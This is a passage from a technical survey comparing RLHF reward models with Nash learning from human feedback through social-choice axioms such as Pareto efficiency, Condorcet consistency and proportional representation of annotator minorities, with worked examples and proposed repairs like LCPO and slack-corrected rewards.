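| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | x | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | c |
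| 2 | b | c | x | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | a |
| 3 | c | a | x | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | b |

With six points for first place, five for second and so on down to zero, *x* gets four points from each annotator, 12 in total. Responses *a*, *b* and *c* each get 6 + 5 + 0 = 11. Without a KL penalty, training on the reward therefore produces a model that always answers *x*. But *a*, *b* and *c* each beat *x* by two to one, and they form a cycle among themselves, so the maximal lottery gives each probability 1/3.

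The lottery gives every annotator something better than *x* two times in three and their last choice one time in three. By PC, all three annotators prefer the lottery, so always answering *x* is not PC-efficient. But if the Borda points are the annotators' actual utilities, *x* is worth 4 to each of them and the lottery is worth 11/3, or about 3.67, so all three prefer *x*, even though their rankings are the same.

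PC ignores how much better one response is than another, while Borda utilities treat every step down a ranking as an equal loss. Stochastic dominance ranks neither the lottery nor *x* above the other, because the lottery is more likely to give one of an annotator's top two responses, while *x* is certain to avoid the worst.

The right verdict depends on how good *x* is. Suppose each annotator's last choice has a utility of 0 and their first choice a utility of 1. Every annotator is better off with *x* if it is worth more than 2/3, and with the lottery if *x* is worth less than 1/2. Between those values, the better option depends on how much they like their second choice. When the last choice is only a dull answer, *x* may be hardly better, and the lottery makes sense. When the last choice is medical advice that could hurt someone, *x* may be worth nearly as much as the best answer, and a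 one-in-three chance of the worst would be far too great a risk. A preference model trained on choices between pairs cannot distinguish these cases.

The three *d* responses have no effect on the maximal lottery, but *x* wins the Borda count only because of them. Without them, *a*, *b* and *c* would have five points each and *x* would have three. Each *d* adds three points to *x*, since everyone ranks *x* above it, but only two to each of *a*, *b* and *c*. With two *d* responses, *x* ties with *a*, *b* and *c* at nine points, and the third puts *x* ahead.

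This makes sense if the sampled responses are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality, because three responses between *x* and last place then suggest a large gap. It makes much less sense if those three are versions of the same mediocre answer. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In this example, *x* wins although no annotator ranks it first or second.

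Near-duplicates can also change which response scores highest. In the colour example, if people are evenly split between versions of the same colour, adding any three paraphrases of red or blue would reduce green to one response in six, and blue would overtake red. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a response arbitrarily similar to an existing one can substantially change the rewards of a standard Bradley–Terry fit. In their case study, GPT-4o-mini answered the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who weighted food, art and romance differently. Answers about romance had the highest average reward at first, but answers about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. When they gave less weight to responses that resembled many others, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards.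 They designed the study to show that the problem can occur, and they draw no conclusion about how often it does. Halpern and colleagues note that an extremely close paraphrase can also change a maximal lottery, although an exact duplicate cannot.

### What happens to the minority

A maximal lottery randomises only in some cases, so it does not guarantee minorities a share of the output. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that if no pair of responses is tied, NLHF without a KL penalty gives a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that response is the winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. They regard this as an advantage over RLHF, which without a penalty tends to give a single response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

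They also proved that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows, if annotators' rankings are drawn at random from a certain model. With three annotators, the probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with many annotators it falls almost in proportion to $1/n$. The model gives each response a weight, and the largest weight is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. With many responses, each is therefore expected to be the favourite of only a tiny share of annotators. The limit on the weights thus excludes prompts where most people like one answer best, so the theorem tells us little about them.

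Even when the lottery mixes responses, it does not weight them by how many annotators rank each one first. In the earlier lopsided cycle, *a* and *b* were each the first choice of two annotators, yet the lottery gave *a* probability 3/5 and *b* probability 1/5.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues make this objection to both methods in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty, RLHF and NLHF both give the first response all the time. If 2% of annotators change their minds, both switch completely to the second. Kim and colleagues propose two axioms to prevent this:

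- *Population-proportional alignment* requires the probability of each response to be at least some positive fraction $\alpha$ of the share of annotators who rank it first. The fraction can depend on the profile, and $\alpha = 1$ means exact proportionality.
- *Population-bounded manipulability* limits how much a group with the same favourite can gain by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the size of the group, and only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain.

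Random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, since it chooses each response with a probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first. But developers can't work out those shares from pairwise comparisons. If half of the annotators rank *a* over *b* over *c* and the other half rank *c* over *b* over *a*, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank *b* over *a* over *c* and the other half rank *c* over *a* over *b*. Yet nobody in the first population ranks *b* first, while half of the annotators in the second population do.

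Kim and colleagues instead use an upper bound on each share. Everyone who ranks $y$ first also prefers it to each rival, so their share cannot exceed

$$u(y) = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y').$$

Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to $u(y)$. For the five people and three colours, the bounds are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the rule picks red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching the shares of first choices. With more responses, the bounds are often too loose for an exact match. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/m$ for every profile, where $m$ is the number of responses, so with 100 responses the limit is 2%.

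Kim and colleagues point out that protecting minorities in this way is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. If 51% prefer one response and 49% prefer another, Condorcet consistency gives the second response no probability, while proportional alignment requires giving it some.

Proportional alignment also conflicts with PC-efficiency. In the earlier example where random dictatorship fails PC-efficiency, two annotators have opposite rankings with *b* in the middle, and a third ranks *b* first. Each response is somebody's favourite, so proportional alignment gives all three some probability. But moving a little probability from *a* and *c* to *b*, in the right amounts, always leaves the first two annotators indifferent by PC and makes the third better off, so the original lottery was not PC-efficient.

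SD-efficiency and proportional alignment are compatible, because random dictatorship has both properties when annotators have no ties. But the rule Kim and colleagues propose is not SD-efficient. In the six-response profile of Echenique and colleagues, $u(y)$ is 1/3 for every response, so the rule gives each one probability 1/6. Moving the probability of *x*, *y* and *z* to *a*, *b* and *c* would improve the lottery for all three annotators and give every annotator's favourite its full share. The maximal lottery, computed from the same pairwise data, is this improved lottery.

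Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much proportionality lowers a method's win rate. They sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings and calculated the win rate as how often each method's choice would beat a film picked at random.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
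| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

RLHF was bound to do well by this measure, because the win rate against a random film is the Borda score. The small gap between RLHF and NLHF suggests that, for these films, majority rule and broad acceptability led to almost equally popular choices. The proportional rule gave up about 18 percentage points of win rate so that every film got at least 49% of its share of first choices. A version with an adjustable parameter covered the range in between. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under one setting of the adjustable rule.

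The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used DPO as the baseline. On invented questions about favourite colours, the proportional rule raised the lowest ratio from 0 to 0.09, but its win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On more realistic prompts with annotators who wanted different levels of expertise, the two methods had nearly the same ratios (0.14 and 0.13) and win rates. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak contrast largely to noise in the model that classified the responses.

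Proportionality can also make a random user less likely to get the answer they prefer. If 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% the other, a model that matches those shares gives a random user their preferred answer 52% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer raises that to 60%, but the minority then never gets its preferred answer. The axiom also counts only first choices, so it does not protect a response like *x* that everyone finds acceptable. This matters for open-ended text, because each annotator may have a slightly different favourite among the countless possible responses. Kim and colleagues therefore grouped the realistic responses into broad categories, so each minority's share depends on how developers draw those categories.

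## Is the method at fault, or the limits of the model?

The proof that maximal lotteries are efficient assumes that developers know every margin exactly and can choose any lottery. The proof that Bradley–Terry fitting can reverse a unanimous preference assumes a restricted reward. Comparing these results is therefore unfair to reward modelling, because only Nash learning is analysed under ideal conditions. A fairer comparison would use the same imperfect model of the annotators for both methods, and then the same KL penalty.

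### Playing the game on a fitted model

NLHF needs the probability $P(y \succ y')$ for any two responses, and a trained model has to supply nearly all of these probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that if the preference model is a difference between two scores, training it is equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. The response with the highest reward is then the predicted Condorcet winner, meaning that the model predicts it beats every other response, so the game's equilibrium gives it all the probability.

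The reversal therefore carries over to NLHF. In the six-response example, the fitted reward put *a* above *w*, the response with features (1.8, 1.1), although all three annotators prefer *w*. A preference model built on these rewards predicts that 52% of annotators prefer *a* to *w*. Without a penalty, a narrow majority is enough to win the game, so NLHF selects *a*, as RLHF would.

Few developers would choose a preference model of this form, since the attraction of a pairwise model is that it can express patterns no reward can, such as cycles. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to compare two answers and then training it on human choices. But flexibility of this kind doesn't guarantee that the model gets unanimous pairs right. To see this, add a single term to the linear model:

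$$\hat P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\langle\theta, x_y - x_{y'}\rangle + \omega\,(x_{y,1}x_{y',2} - x_{y,2}x_{y',1})\big).$$

The new term changes sign when the two responses swap places, as it should, and it lets the model represent cycles. Suppose developers train this model on *a* = (2, 1), *b* = (1, 1) and *c* = (0, 0). Two of the three annotators rank these in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and the third ranks them in reverse. The parameters $\theta = (0, \ln 2)$ and $\omega = \ln 2$ reproduce all three pairwise vote shares exactly, which no reward function can do.

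With the extra term, the model ranks *c′* above *c*, which corrects the original reversal. But for *a* against *w*, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.3 ln 2, or about 0.21, so the model predicts that 55% of annotators prefer *a*. If the available responses are *a*, *b*, *c* and *w*, the equilibrium still puts all probability on *a*. The model fits its training data perfectly, but its prediction for *a* against *w* is less accurate than the linear model's.

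Collecting comparisons of *w* might correct this pair but would not remove the problem, because the copying argument of Ge and colleagues also applies here. If developers duplicate every response and move the copy of *a* a short enough distance towards *w*, the best parameters hardly change, and the model still predicts that *a* beats its copy, even though every annotator prefers the copy.

No published theorem appears to guarantee Pareto efficiency for NLHF with a restricted pairwise model, and this example rules out a guarantee that covers all such models. Hollender and Kraiczy's negative theorems concern only scalar rewards. Theoretical work on the game often avoids the question. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), for instance, works directly with a full matrix of preference probabilities for each prompt, so it needs no assumptions about how a model would approximate them.

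### How accurate the preference model has to be

Exact margins are more than the game needs. Suppose every predicted margin is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Let *a* be a response that all annotators prefer to *d*, and let $p$ be a maximal lottery for the predicted margins $\hat M$. If $p$ gives *d* some probability, moving that probability to *a* must not produce a lottery that beats $p$, so

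$$\sum_y p(y)\,\big[\hat M(a,y) - \hat M(d,y)\big] \;\le\; 0.$$

With the true margins, no bracket would be negative, and the brackets for $y = a$ and $y = d$ would both equal 1, so the sum would be at least $p(a) + p(d)$. Using predicted margins changes the sum by at most $2\varepsilon$, so $p(a) + p(d) \le 2\varepsilon$. If the predicted vote shares are always within two percentage points of the truth, the predicted margins are within 0.04 of the true ones, and the lottery gives *d* a probability of at most 8%.

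Reward maximisation without a penalty lacks this protection against small errors. If *a* and *d* have nearly equal highest rewards, an arbitrarily small error in those rewards can move all the probability from one to the other.

However, it is hard to keep errors small on every pair. A pairwise model predicts an even split between two identical responses. If its predictions change smoothly with the features, it must also predict a nearly even split between two almost identical responses, even when every annotator prefers the same one and the true margin is 1. Such mistakes are usually harmless because the responses are similar, but they show that the bound can't apply to every pair. Munos and colleagues also concede that with an approximate model or limited data, the quality of a preference model depends on how many comparisons of similar responses it was trained on.

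Munos and colleagues' experiment on summarising text shows how hard it is to separate the method from the model. They trained several versions of NLHF and an RLHF baseline, and used PaLM 2 Large, a large language model, to compare the results. The best NLHF version, which was trained against a blend of the current model and a small share of the base model, beat RLHF in 60% of comparisons. The version trained only against the base model beat RLHF in 15%. So the choice of opponent made more difference than the choice between NLHF and RLHF. The researchers did not tune the algorithms individually, and they warn that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the preference model and the reward model. They present the experiment as a demonstration that NLHF can be implemented.

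### Adding the same penalty to both

In the version of the game with a KL penalty, one player chooses $\pi$, the other chooses $\pi'$, and the first player's payoff is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where a larger $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The first player therefore faces the same problem as in RLHF, with $P(y \succ \pi')$ as the reward and $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$. At the equilibrium, which is unique, both players use the same distribution, so it satisfies

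$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) states the equilibrium condition in an equivalent form. It also shows that when the preference probabilities are known and the step size is small enough, each update shrinks the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at least a constant factor.

The quantity $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the Borda score of $y$ against a random rival drawn from the trained model. A free-score reward model also ranks responses by Borda score, but the rival comes from the distribution that supplied the comparison data. With a penalty, both methods therefore raise the probability of responses that do well against a random rival.

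With a KL penalty, neither RLHF nor NLHF guarantees ex post efficiency, since both keep some probability on every response that the base model might give. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the penalty makes RLHF a compromise between the annotators' preferences and a base model that is not guaranteed to be aligned. The same objection applies to NLHF with a penalty.

A weaker test is whether training favours *a* relative to where the base model started. The model passes if

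$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(d)} \;>\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(d)}$$

whenever every annotator prefers *a* to *d*. In RLHF, training multiplies the odds of *a* over *d* by $e^{\beta(r(a)-r(d))}$, so the exact optimum passes if and only if the reward ranks all unanimous pairs correctly. Free-score Bradley–Terry does this when all responses face the same distribution of rivals.

In the game, training multiplies the odds by $e^{(P(a \succ \pi^*) - P(d \succ \pi^*))/\tau}$. The difference in the exponent is

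$$P(a \succ \pi^*) - P(d \succ \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\big[P(a \succ y) - P(d \succ y)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^*(a) + \pi^*(d)}{2}.$$

As in the proof for Borda scores, no bracket is negative. The brackets for $y = a$ and $y = d$ are both 1/2, which gives the bound. The exact game therefore also passes, but the proof assumes that annotators have consistent rankings, as does the proof for free-score Bradley–Terry.

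A restricted reward can fail the test. In the six-response example, the reward for *a* exceeds that for *w* by about 0.076, so at $\beta = 10$ training roughly doubles the odds of *a* over *w*, even though everyone prefers *w*. NLHF also fails if it uses preferences predicted from the same rewards, though at $\tau = 0.1$ it multiplies these odds by at most 1.2. This factor is smaller because converting rewards into win probabilities compresses all the gaps, including those that the reward gets right, so it is not evidence of greater accuracy.

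### How much a unanimous preference counts

Passing the test may change the output very little. If every annotator ranks *d* directly below *a*, the two responses have the same results against everything else, and the bound above becomes an equality. At $\tau = 0.1$, if the pair makes up 1% of the model's output, the odds of *a* over *d* are multiplied by $e^{0.05}$, an increase of about 5%. Free-score Bradley–Terry behaves similarly, because the gap between the two Borda scores is half the pair's combined share of the comparison data.

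This matters for language models because almost every individual response is rare. Unanimity has more effect when it covers whole classes of responses. If everyone prefers every concise answer to every rambling one, the combined frequency of the two classes replaces the frequency of the pair, at least on average, and the pressure against rambling can be strong.

The penalties in the two methods use different scales, so comparing them at $\tau = 1/\beta$ would be misleading. A better comparison lets both models move equally far from the base model. Take Ana, Bob and Carla with the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and suppose the base model gives each one 25% of the time. With exact vote shares and free scores, these two outputs both have a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base model:

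| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 33% | 27% | 35% | 5% |
| RLHF with free scores, β ≈ 1.47 | 46% | 17% | 27% | 10% |

RLHF outputs *d*, the rambling version of *a*, twice as often as the game does. RLHF uses part of its permitted movement to favour *a* over *b* and *c*, while the game uses most of its movement to avoid *d*. Other profiles may give a different result, but a general guarantee favours the game.

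For any rival distribution $q$, the equilibrium condition implies

$$P(\pi^* \succ q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{base}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\text{base}})\big].$$

If $q$ is no further from the base model than $\pi^*$ is, the bracket is not negative, so $q$ cannot beat $\pi^*$. The averaging argument that proved PC-efficiency then shows that no such $q$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ for every annotator and better for one, whether the annotators judge by PC or by stochastic dominance. As long as the preference probabilities are exact, the efficiency theorem therefore still holds under the penalty, but it is restricted to such distributions.

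RLHF does not have the same property under PC, even with free scores. In the seven-response example, *x* has the highest Borda score, but by PC all three annotators prefer an even lottery between *a*, *b* and *c* to *x*. Suppose the base model gives all seven responses equally often. At a large $\beta$, RLHF returns *x* almost every time, and its KL divergence from the base model is close to ln 7, or 1.95. The even lottery's divergence is only 0.85.

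The methods can also be compared by average utility under equal penalties. Halpern and colleagues describe a setting in which annotators have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose noisily, each according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method obtains, in the worst case consistent with the vote shares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proved that penalised NLHF keeps essentially the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from such data, when the comparison is limited to distributions no further from the base model. It also found that the distortion of RLHF is exponentially worse under the penalty. Both results concern worst cases and take the vote shares as known, so they are of little use for judging a preference model that gets the shares wrong.

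### What the features discard and what a score cannot express

If both methods use the same features, one part of the error is common to them and another belongs only to the reward model. Dong and colleagues found an exact way to separate the two. Their reward model first converts each response into features $\phi(y)$ and then computes a score from the features alone, so responses with identical features get identical rewards. Let $P_\phi(y \succ y')$ be the average vote share over all pairs whose features match those of $y$ and $y'$. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that knew every vote share, is

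$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\phi)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi \,\|\, \hat P_r)\big],$$

where $\hat P_r(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ is the reward model's prediction and each KL divergence compares two probabilities for a single choice. The first term, the *embedding loss*, is what the features discard. The second, the *agreement cost*, is the reward's failure to match what remains. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for all pairs with matching features, so only their average vote share affects how well that prediction fits.

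The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle of two-to-one majorities. Two yes-or-no features together distinguish all three responses. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward predicts an even split on every pair, so the agreement cost is 0.057 per comparison of different responses. If the model has only the first feature, it can't tell two of the responses apart. The average vote shares all become one half, which a constant reward matches perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.057, so dropping the second feature hides the cycle without reducing the total error.

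A pairwise model with a free entry for every pair of feature descriptions would predict $P_\phi$ exactly, which would remove the agreement cost but leave the embedding loss unchanged. So if *a* and *d* have identical features, neither NLHF nor RLHF can tell them apart, and neither changes the odds between them, even if the annotators are unanimous. Only the agreement cost can be attributed to using a single score, and part of it may instead come from a score function that is too simple, such as a linear one.

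Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated annotators and on three human preference datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot dialogues). For the human data, they computed features with pretrained sentence encoders. As they increased the number of features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets.

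These trends follow the theory, but it doesn't explain why the total loss tends to be lowest at an intermediate number of features. If a larger set of features preserves every distinction that a smaller set makes, developers can still use any reward built on the smaller set, so adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss. A rise could mean that gradient descent stopped before reaching the best fit, or that the larger set merged responses that the smaller one separated. In the DPO experiments, the total could also rise because the researchers averaged a fixed model's implied rewards within each group of matching responses instead of refitting them. The results don't show that developers should deliberately use coarse features.

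Repeated training adds another difficulty because each round changes the responses that annotators compare. Dong and colleagues proved that alternating between fitting a reward and shifting the model towards high-reward responses need not reduce either source of error. Over ten rounds with simulated annotators, the total excess loss increased. Munos and colleagues expect NLHF to work better under repeated training, since developers can keep a preference model and add new comparisons to it, but must relearn a reward when the responses being compared change. That advantage depends on the preference model staying accurate for the new responses.

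A model with a low excess loss can still violate unanimity. The linear reward fitted to *a*, *b* and *c* has an excess loss of only 0.006, yet it ranks *a* above *w*, even though every annotator prefers *w* to *a*. The pairwise model with the extra term has no excess loss on those three responses, and it predicts an even larger majority for *a* over *w*.

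## Can the failure be repaired without giving up reward models?

A reward model can have a low total loss and still misrank pairs on which everyone agrees, so a repair has to change the labels, the rule that turns them into a reward, the choice of comparisons or the form of the reward. Researchers have tried all four. Each repair keeps one score per response, so developers could leave the reinforcement-learning stage unchanged.

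### Fitting the majority's labels

The smallest change is to replace the vote counts with the majority's choice on each pair. For a linear reward, Ge and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(y,\,y')} \ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs in which a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$.

Majority labels restore PMC. If a linear reward ranks the responses as the majority does, scaling it up brings the total loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, which is zero for Bradley–Terry. A reward that reverses even one majority preference has a loss of at least $\ell(0)$ on that pair, which is ln 2 for Bradley–Terry, so it cannot be the best fit. This argument fails with the full vote counts, because the loss on the minority's votes grows without limit as the reward gaps widen.

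Majority labels omit the size of each majority, so they cannot determine how far apart two rewards should be. If a linear reward can fit all the labels, its weights keep growing until training stops. The reward can also still violate unanimous preferences, because no rule that produces a linear reward from majorities alone can respect them in every profile.

### Filling the ranking from the top

A rule that always respects unanimity therefore needs information about which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues use this information in *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* (LCPO). A response's Copeland score is the number of majority contests it wins. LCPO allows only rankings that a linear reward can express and that agree with every unanimous preference. Among the responses ranked first in at least one of these rankings, it gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland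 score. It then fills second place in the same way, with first place fixed, and continues to the bottom.

Each check is a linear program. It looks for weights $\theta$ with

$$r_\theta(y) \;\ge\; r_\theta(y') + 1$$

for every pair whose order is unanimous or follows from the places filled so far. The 1 only rules out ties, since developers can scale the weights up to make any positive gap at least 1.

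The nine-response example shows how the extra information changes LCPO's choice. Response *s* wins all eight of its majority contests, but no linear reward can put it first. Responses $e_1$ and $e_2$ come next, with six wins each. If no annotator ranks $e_1$ first, all five prefer *s* to $e_1$, so LCPO puts $e_2$ first. If no annotator ranks $e_2$ first, LCPO puts $e_1$ first, although the majorities are the same.

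LCPO requires every annotator's ranking to come from a weight vector. Each annotator's ranking then meets both of the rule's conditions, so there is always at least one ranking to choose from. LCPO satisfies PMC because it returns the Copeland ranking whenever that ranking meets both conditions. It also satisfies majority consistency, because a response that most annotators rank first has the highest Copeland score, and the ranking of any of those annotators shows that a linear reward can put it first.

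Finally, LCPO satisfies *winner monotonicity*, meaning that the top response stays first if an annotator moves it up. Such a move can raise only that response's Copeland score, and any new unanimous preference it creates favours that response, so no other response can overtake it.

LCPO lacks *separability*, which requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it also produces that ranking for the combined group. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven responses in which LCPO ranks *a* above *b* for a group of five annotators and for a group of three, but *b* above *a* for all eight together. Adding unanimity constraints to other rules can also destroy separability. Choosing the linear reward that reverses the fewest individual comparisons satisfies separability but not Pareto optimality. Requiring that reward to respect unanimous pairs restores Pareto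 optimality but loses separability, because a pair on which one group is unanimous may no longer be unanimous after the groups merge.

The more serious limitation for language models is that LCPO guarantees Pareto efficiency only among the responses it ranks. In the six-response example about lending money, it returns the majority's order, *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*. The weights (20, 60) on firmness and warmth satisfy every constraint, so a linear program could return them. But if a new response is less firm than another by 1 and warmer by 0.3, all three annotators prefer it, while these weights give it a reward that is lower by 2. To agree with the annotators whenever they are unanimous, a reward with a positive weight on firmness must give warmth at least four times as much weight, but the six responses require only a little more than twice as much.

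The sizes of the rewards are also largely arbitrary. With the weights (20, 60), the gap between *a* and *a′* is 2 and the gap between *b′* and *c′* is 77, although two of the three annotators prefer the higher-scoring response in each case. KL-penalised training would treat these gaps as very different degrees of preference. Developers could rescale all the rewards together, but that would not change their proportions, which LCPO does not determine.

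### Choosing the comparisons

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and ask which comparisons would make it satisfy Pareto optimality. They extend the axiom to responses that nobody has compared. Since linear preferences depend only on directions, the extended axiom requires that if all annotators like a direction $x$, meaning that $\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0$ for every annotator's vector $v_i$, then the learned reward vector $\theta$ must also satisfy $\langle\theta, x\rangle > 0$.

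Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear fit satisfies the extended axiom when the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference vector has length 1, and all annotators judge the same comparisons. They also assume that at least two annotators have weight vectors in different directions, which ensures that a best fit exists. The loss $\ell$ must be convex, never decreasing and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

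The proof uses the symmetry of the data. Among weight vectors $\theta$ of the same length, the loss from annotator $i$'s comparisons depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $v_i$, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose that $\theta$ gets a unanimous direction $x$ wrong, so that $\langle\theta,x\rangle < 0$. Reflecting $\theta$ in the plane perpendicular to $x$ gives

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\langle\theta,x\rangle\,x,$$

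which has the same length as $\theta$. For every annotator,

$$\langle\theta', v_i\rangle = \langle\theta,v_i\rangle - 2\langle\theta,x\rangle\langle x,v_i\rangle \;>\; \langle\theta,v_i\rangle.$$

The reflected vector makes a smaller angle with every annotator's vector than $\theta$ does, so it lowers the loss for all of them, which means $\theta$ was not the best fit. (Hollender and Kraiczy move $\theta$ towards $x$ and then restore its length; the reflection does both in one step.) Maximal lotteries are efficient for a similar reason.

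For the Bradley–Terry loss, symmetry even gives the direction of the best fit:

$$\theta^* \;\propto\; \sum_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

This is the sum of the annotators' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. In the six-response example, two annotators have the vector (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0), so uniform comparisons would produce a reward in the direction (−0.17, 0.65). This reward ranks *c′* above *c* and puts *w*, the response that everyone preferred to *a*, above *a*. It also ranks *a′* above *a*, although two of the three annotators prefer *a*, because its weight on firmness is slightly negative.

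PMC can therefore fail even with ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for strictly convex losses but doubt that PMC is desirable here. If annotators fall into two groups, each with its own weight vector, PMC makes the reward follow the larger group completely and switch to the other group as soon as that group passes 50%. The averaged direction moves gradually between the two vectors as the group sizes change.

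Without the requirement of equal lengths, the result can fail. Suppose directions are uniform but vertical comparisons are 10% longer than horizontal ones, with lengths in between following an ellipse. Suppose also that two groups of nearly equal size have almost opposite values, and the slightly larger group has the vector (1, 1). The fitted reward then points about one degree away from (1, 1), on the side away from the smaller group's vector. The groups agree on only a narrow range of directions, and a one-degree tilt is enough to make the reward disagree with both groups there. The result still holds if lengths vary at random, provided that they are bounded and have the same distribution for every direction and annotator.

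### How close real data could come

Developers can easily make the difference vectors equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss, which leaves linear annotators' preferences unchanged. Covering all directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Developers could then give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collect more if there are too few.

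The theorem also covers comparisons that become uniform after an invertible linear map of the feature space, because such a map does not change which rankings linear rewards can express. Under Bradley–Terry, this includes differences between responses whose features follow a multivariate normal distribution, even a very elongated one. In that case, scaling every difference to length 1 without also rebalancing the directions could invalidate the guarantee.

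Answers to a single prompt may be far from normally distributed. If they fall into a few clusters, such as recommendations, balanced discussions and questions, most comparisons point along the lines between clusters, and no stretch makes their directions uniform, as in the six-response example. Reweighting can't help with a direction in which no pair of responses differs, and developers can't easily produce a response with features of their choice. When they also train the embedding, the directions change during training. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need, which matters because embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

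### Correcting each response

Nasipuri and colleagues accept the annotators and comparisons as they are and relax the reward. Each response $y$ gets its own correction, or *slack*, $\varepsilon_y$:

$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y) = \langle\theta,x_y\rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

With unlimited slack this would be a free-score model, which can express any ranking, so they look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms:

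$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon}\quad & \sum_y |\varepsilon_y| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y) - r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y') \ge \eta \quad\text{for all } (y,y')\in\mathcal{P}, \\
& -1 \le \theta_j \le 1 \quad\text{for every feature } j.
\end{aligned}$$

The margin $\eta$ is the smallest allowed gap between the two rewards in a constrained pair. The limits on $\theta$ fix the scale. Without them, larger weights could make the necessary slack look negligible.

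The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the unanimous pairs and as many majority pairs as can be satisfied together. If the majorities form a cycle, the method lists the responses from fewest majority defeats to most and drops every majority preference that contradicts the list. It never drops a unanimous pair. If everyone prefers *a* to *d*, then any response that beats *a* by majority also beats *d*, and *a* itself beats *d*, so *a* has fewer defeats than *d*. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first. The corrected reward therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, PMC and Condorcet consistency, even if the annotators are not linear.

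LCPO returns nothing if no linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, whereas the slack program always has a solution. The slack program is also a single linear program, while LCPO might have to solve about two million of them for 2,000 responses.

With $m$ responses, the total slack is never more than $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. Setting $\theta$ to zero and spacing the corrections $\eta$ apart uses exactly this much, which is $9\eta$ for six responses. Some profiles need at least half this much slack, for example when all annotators share one ranking but the responses have almost identical features. Developers can keep the bound below a constant by shrinking $\eta$ in proportion to $1/m^2$, but this also shrinks the gaps that the program guarantees.

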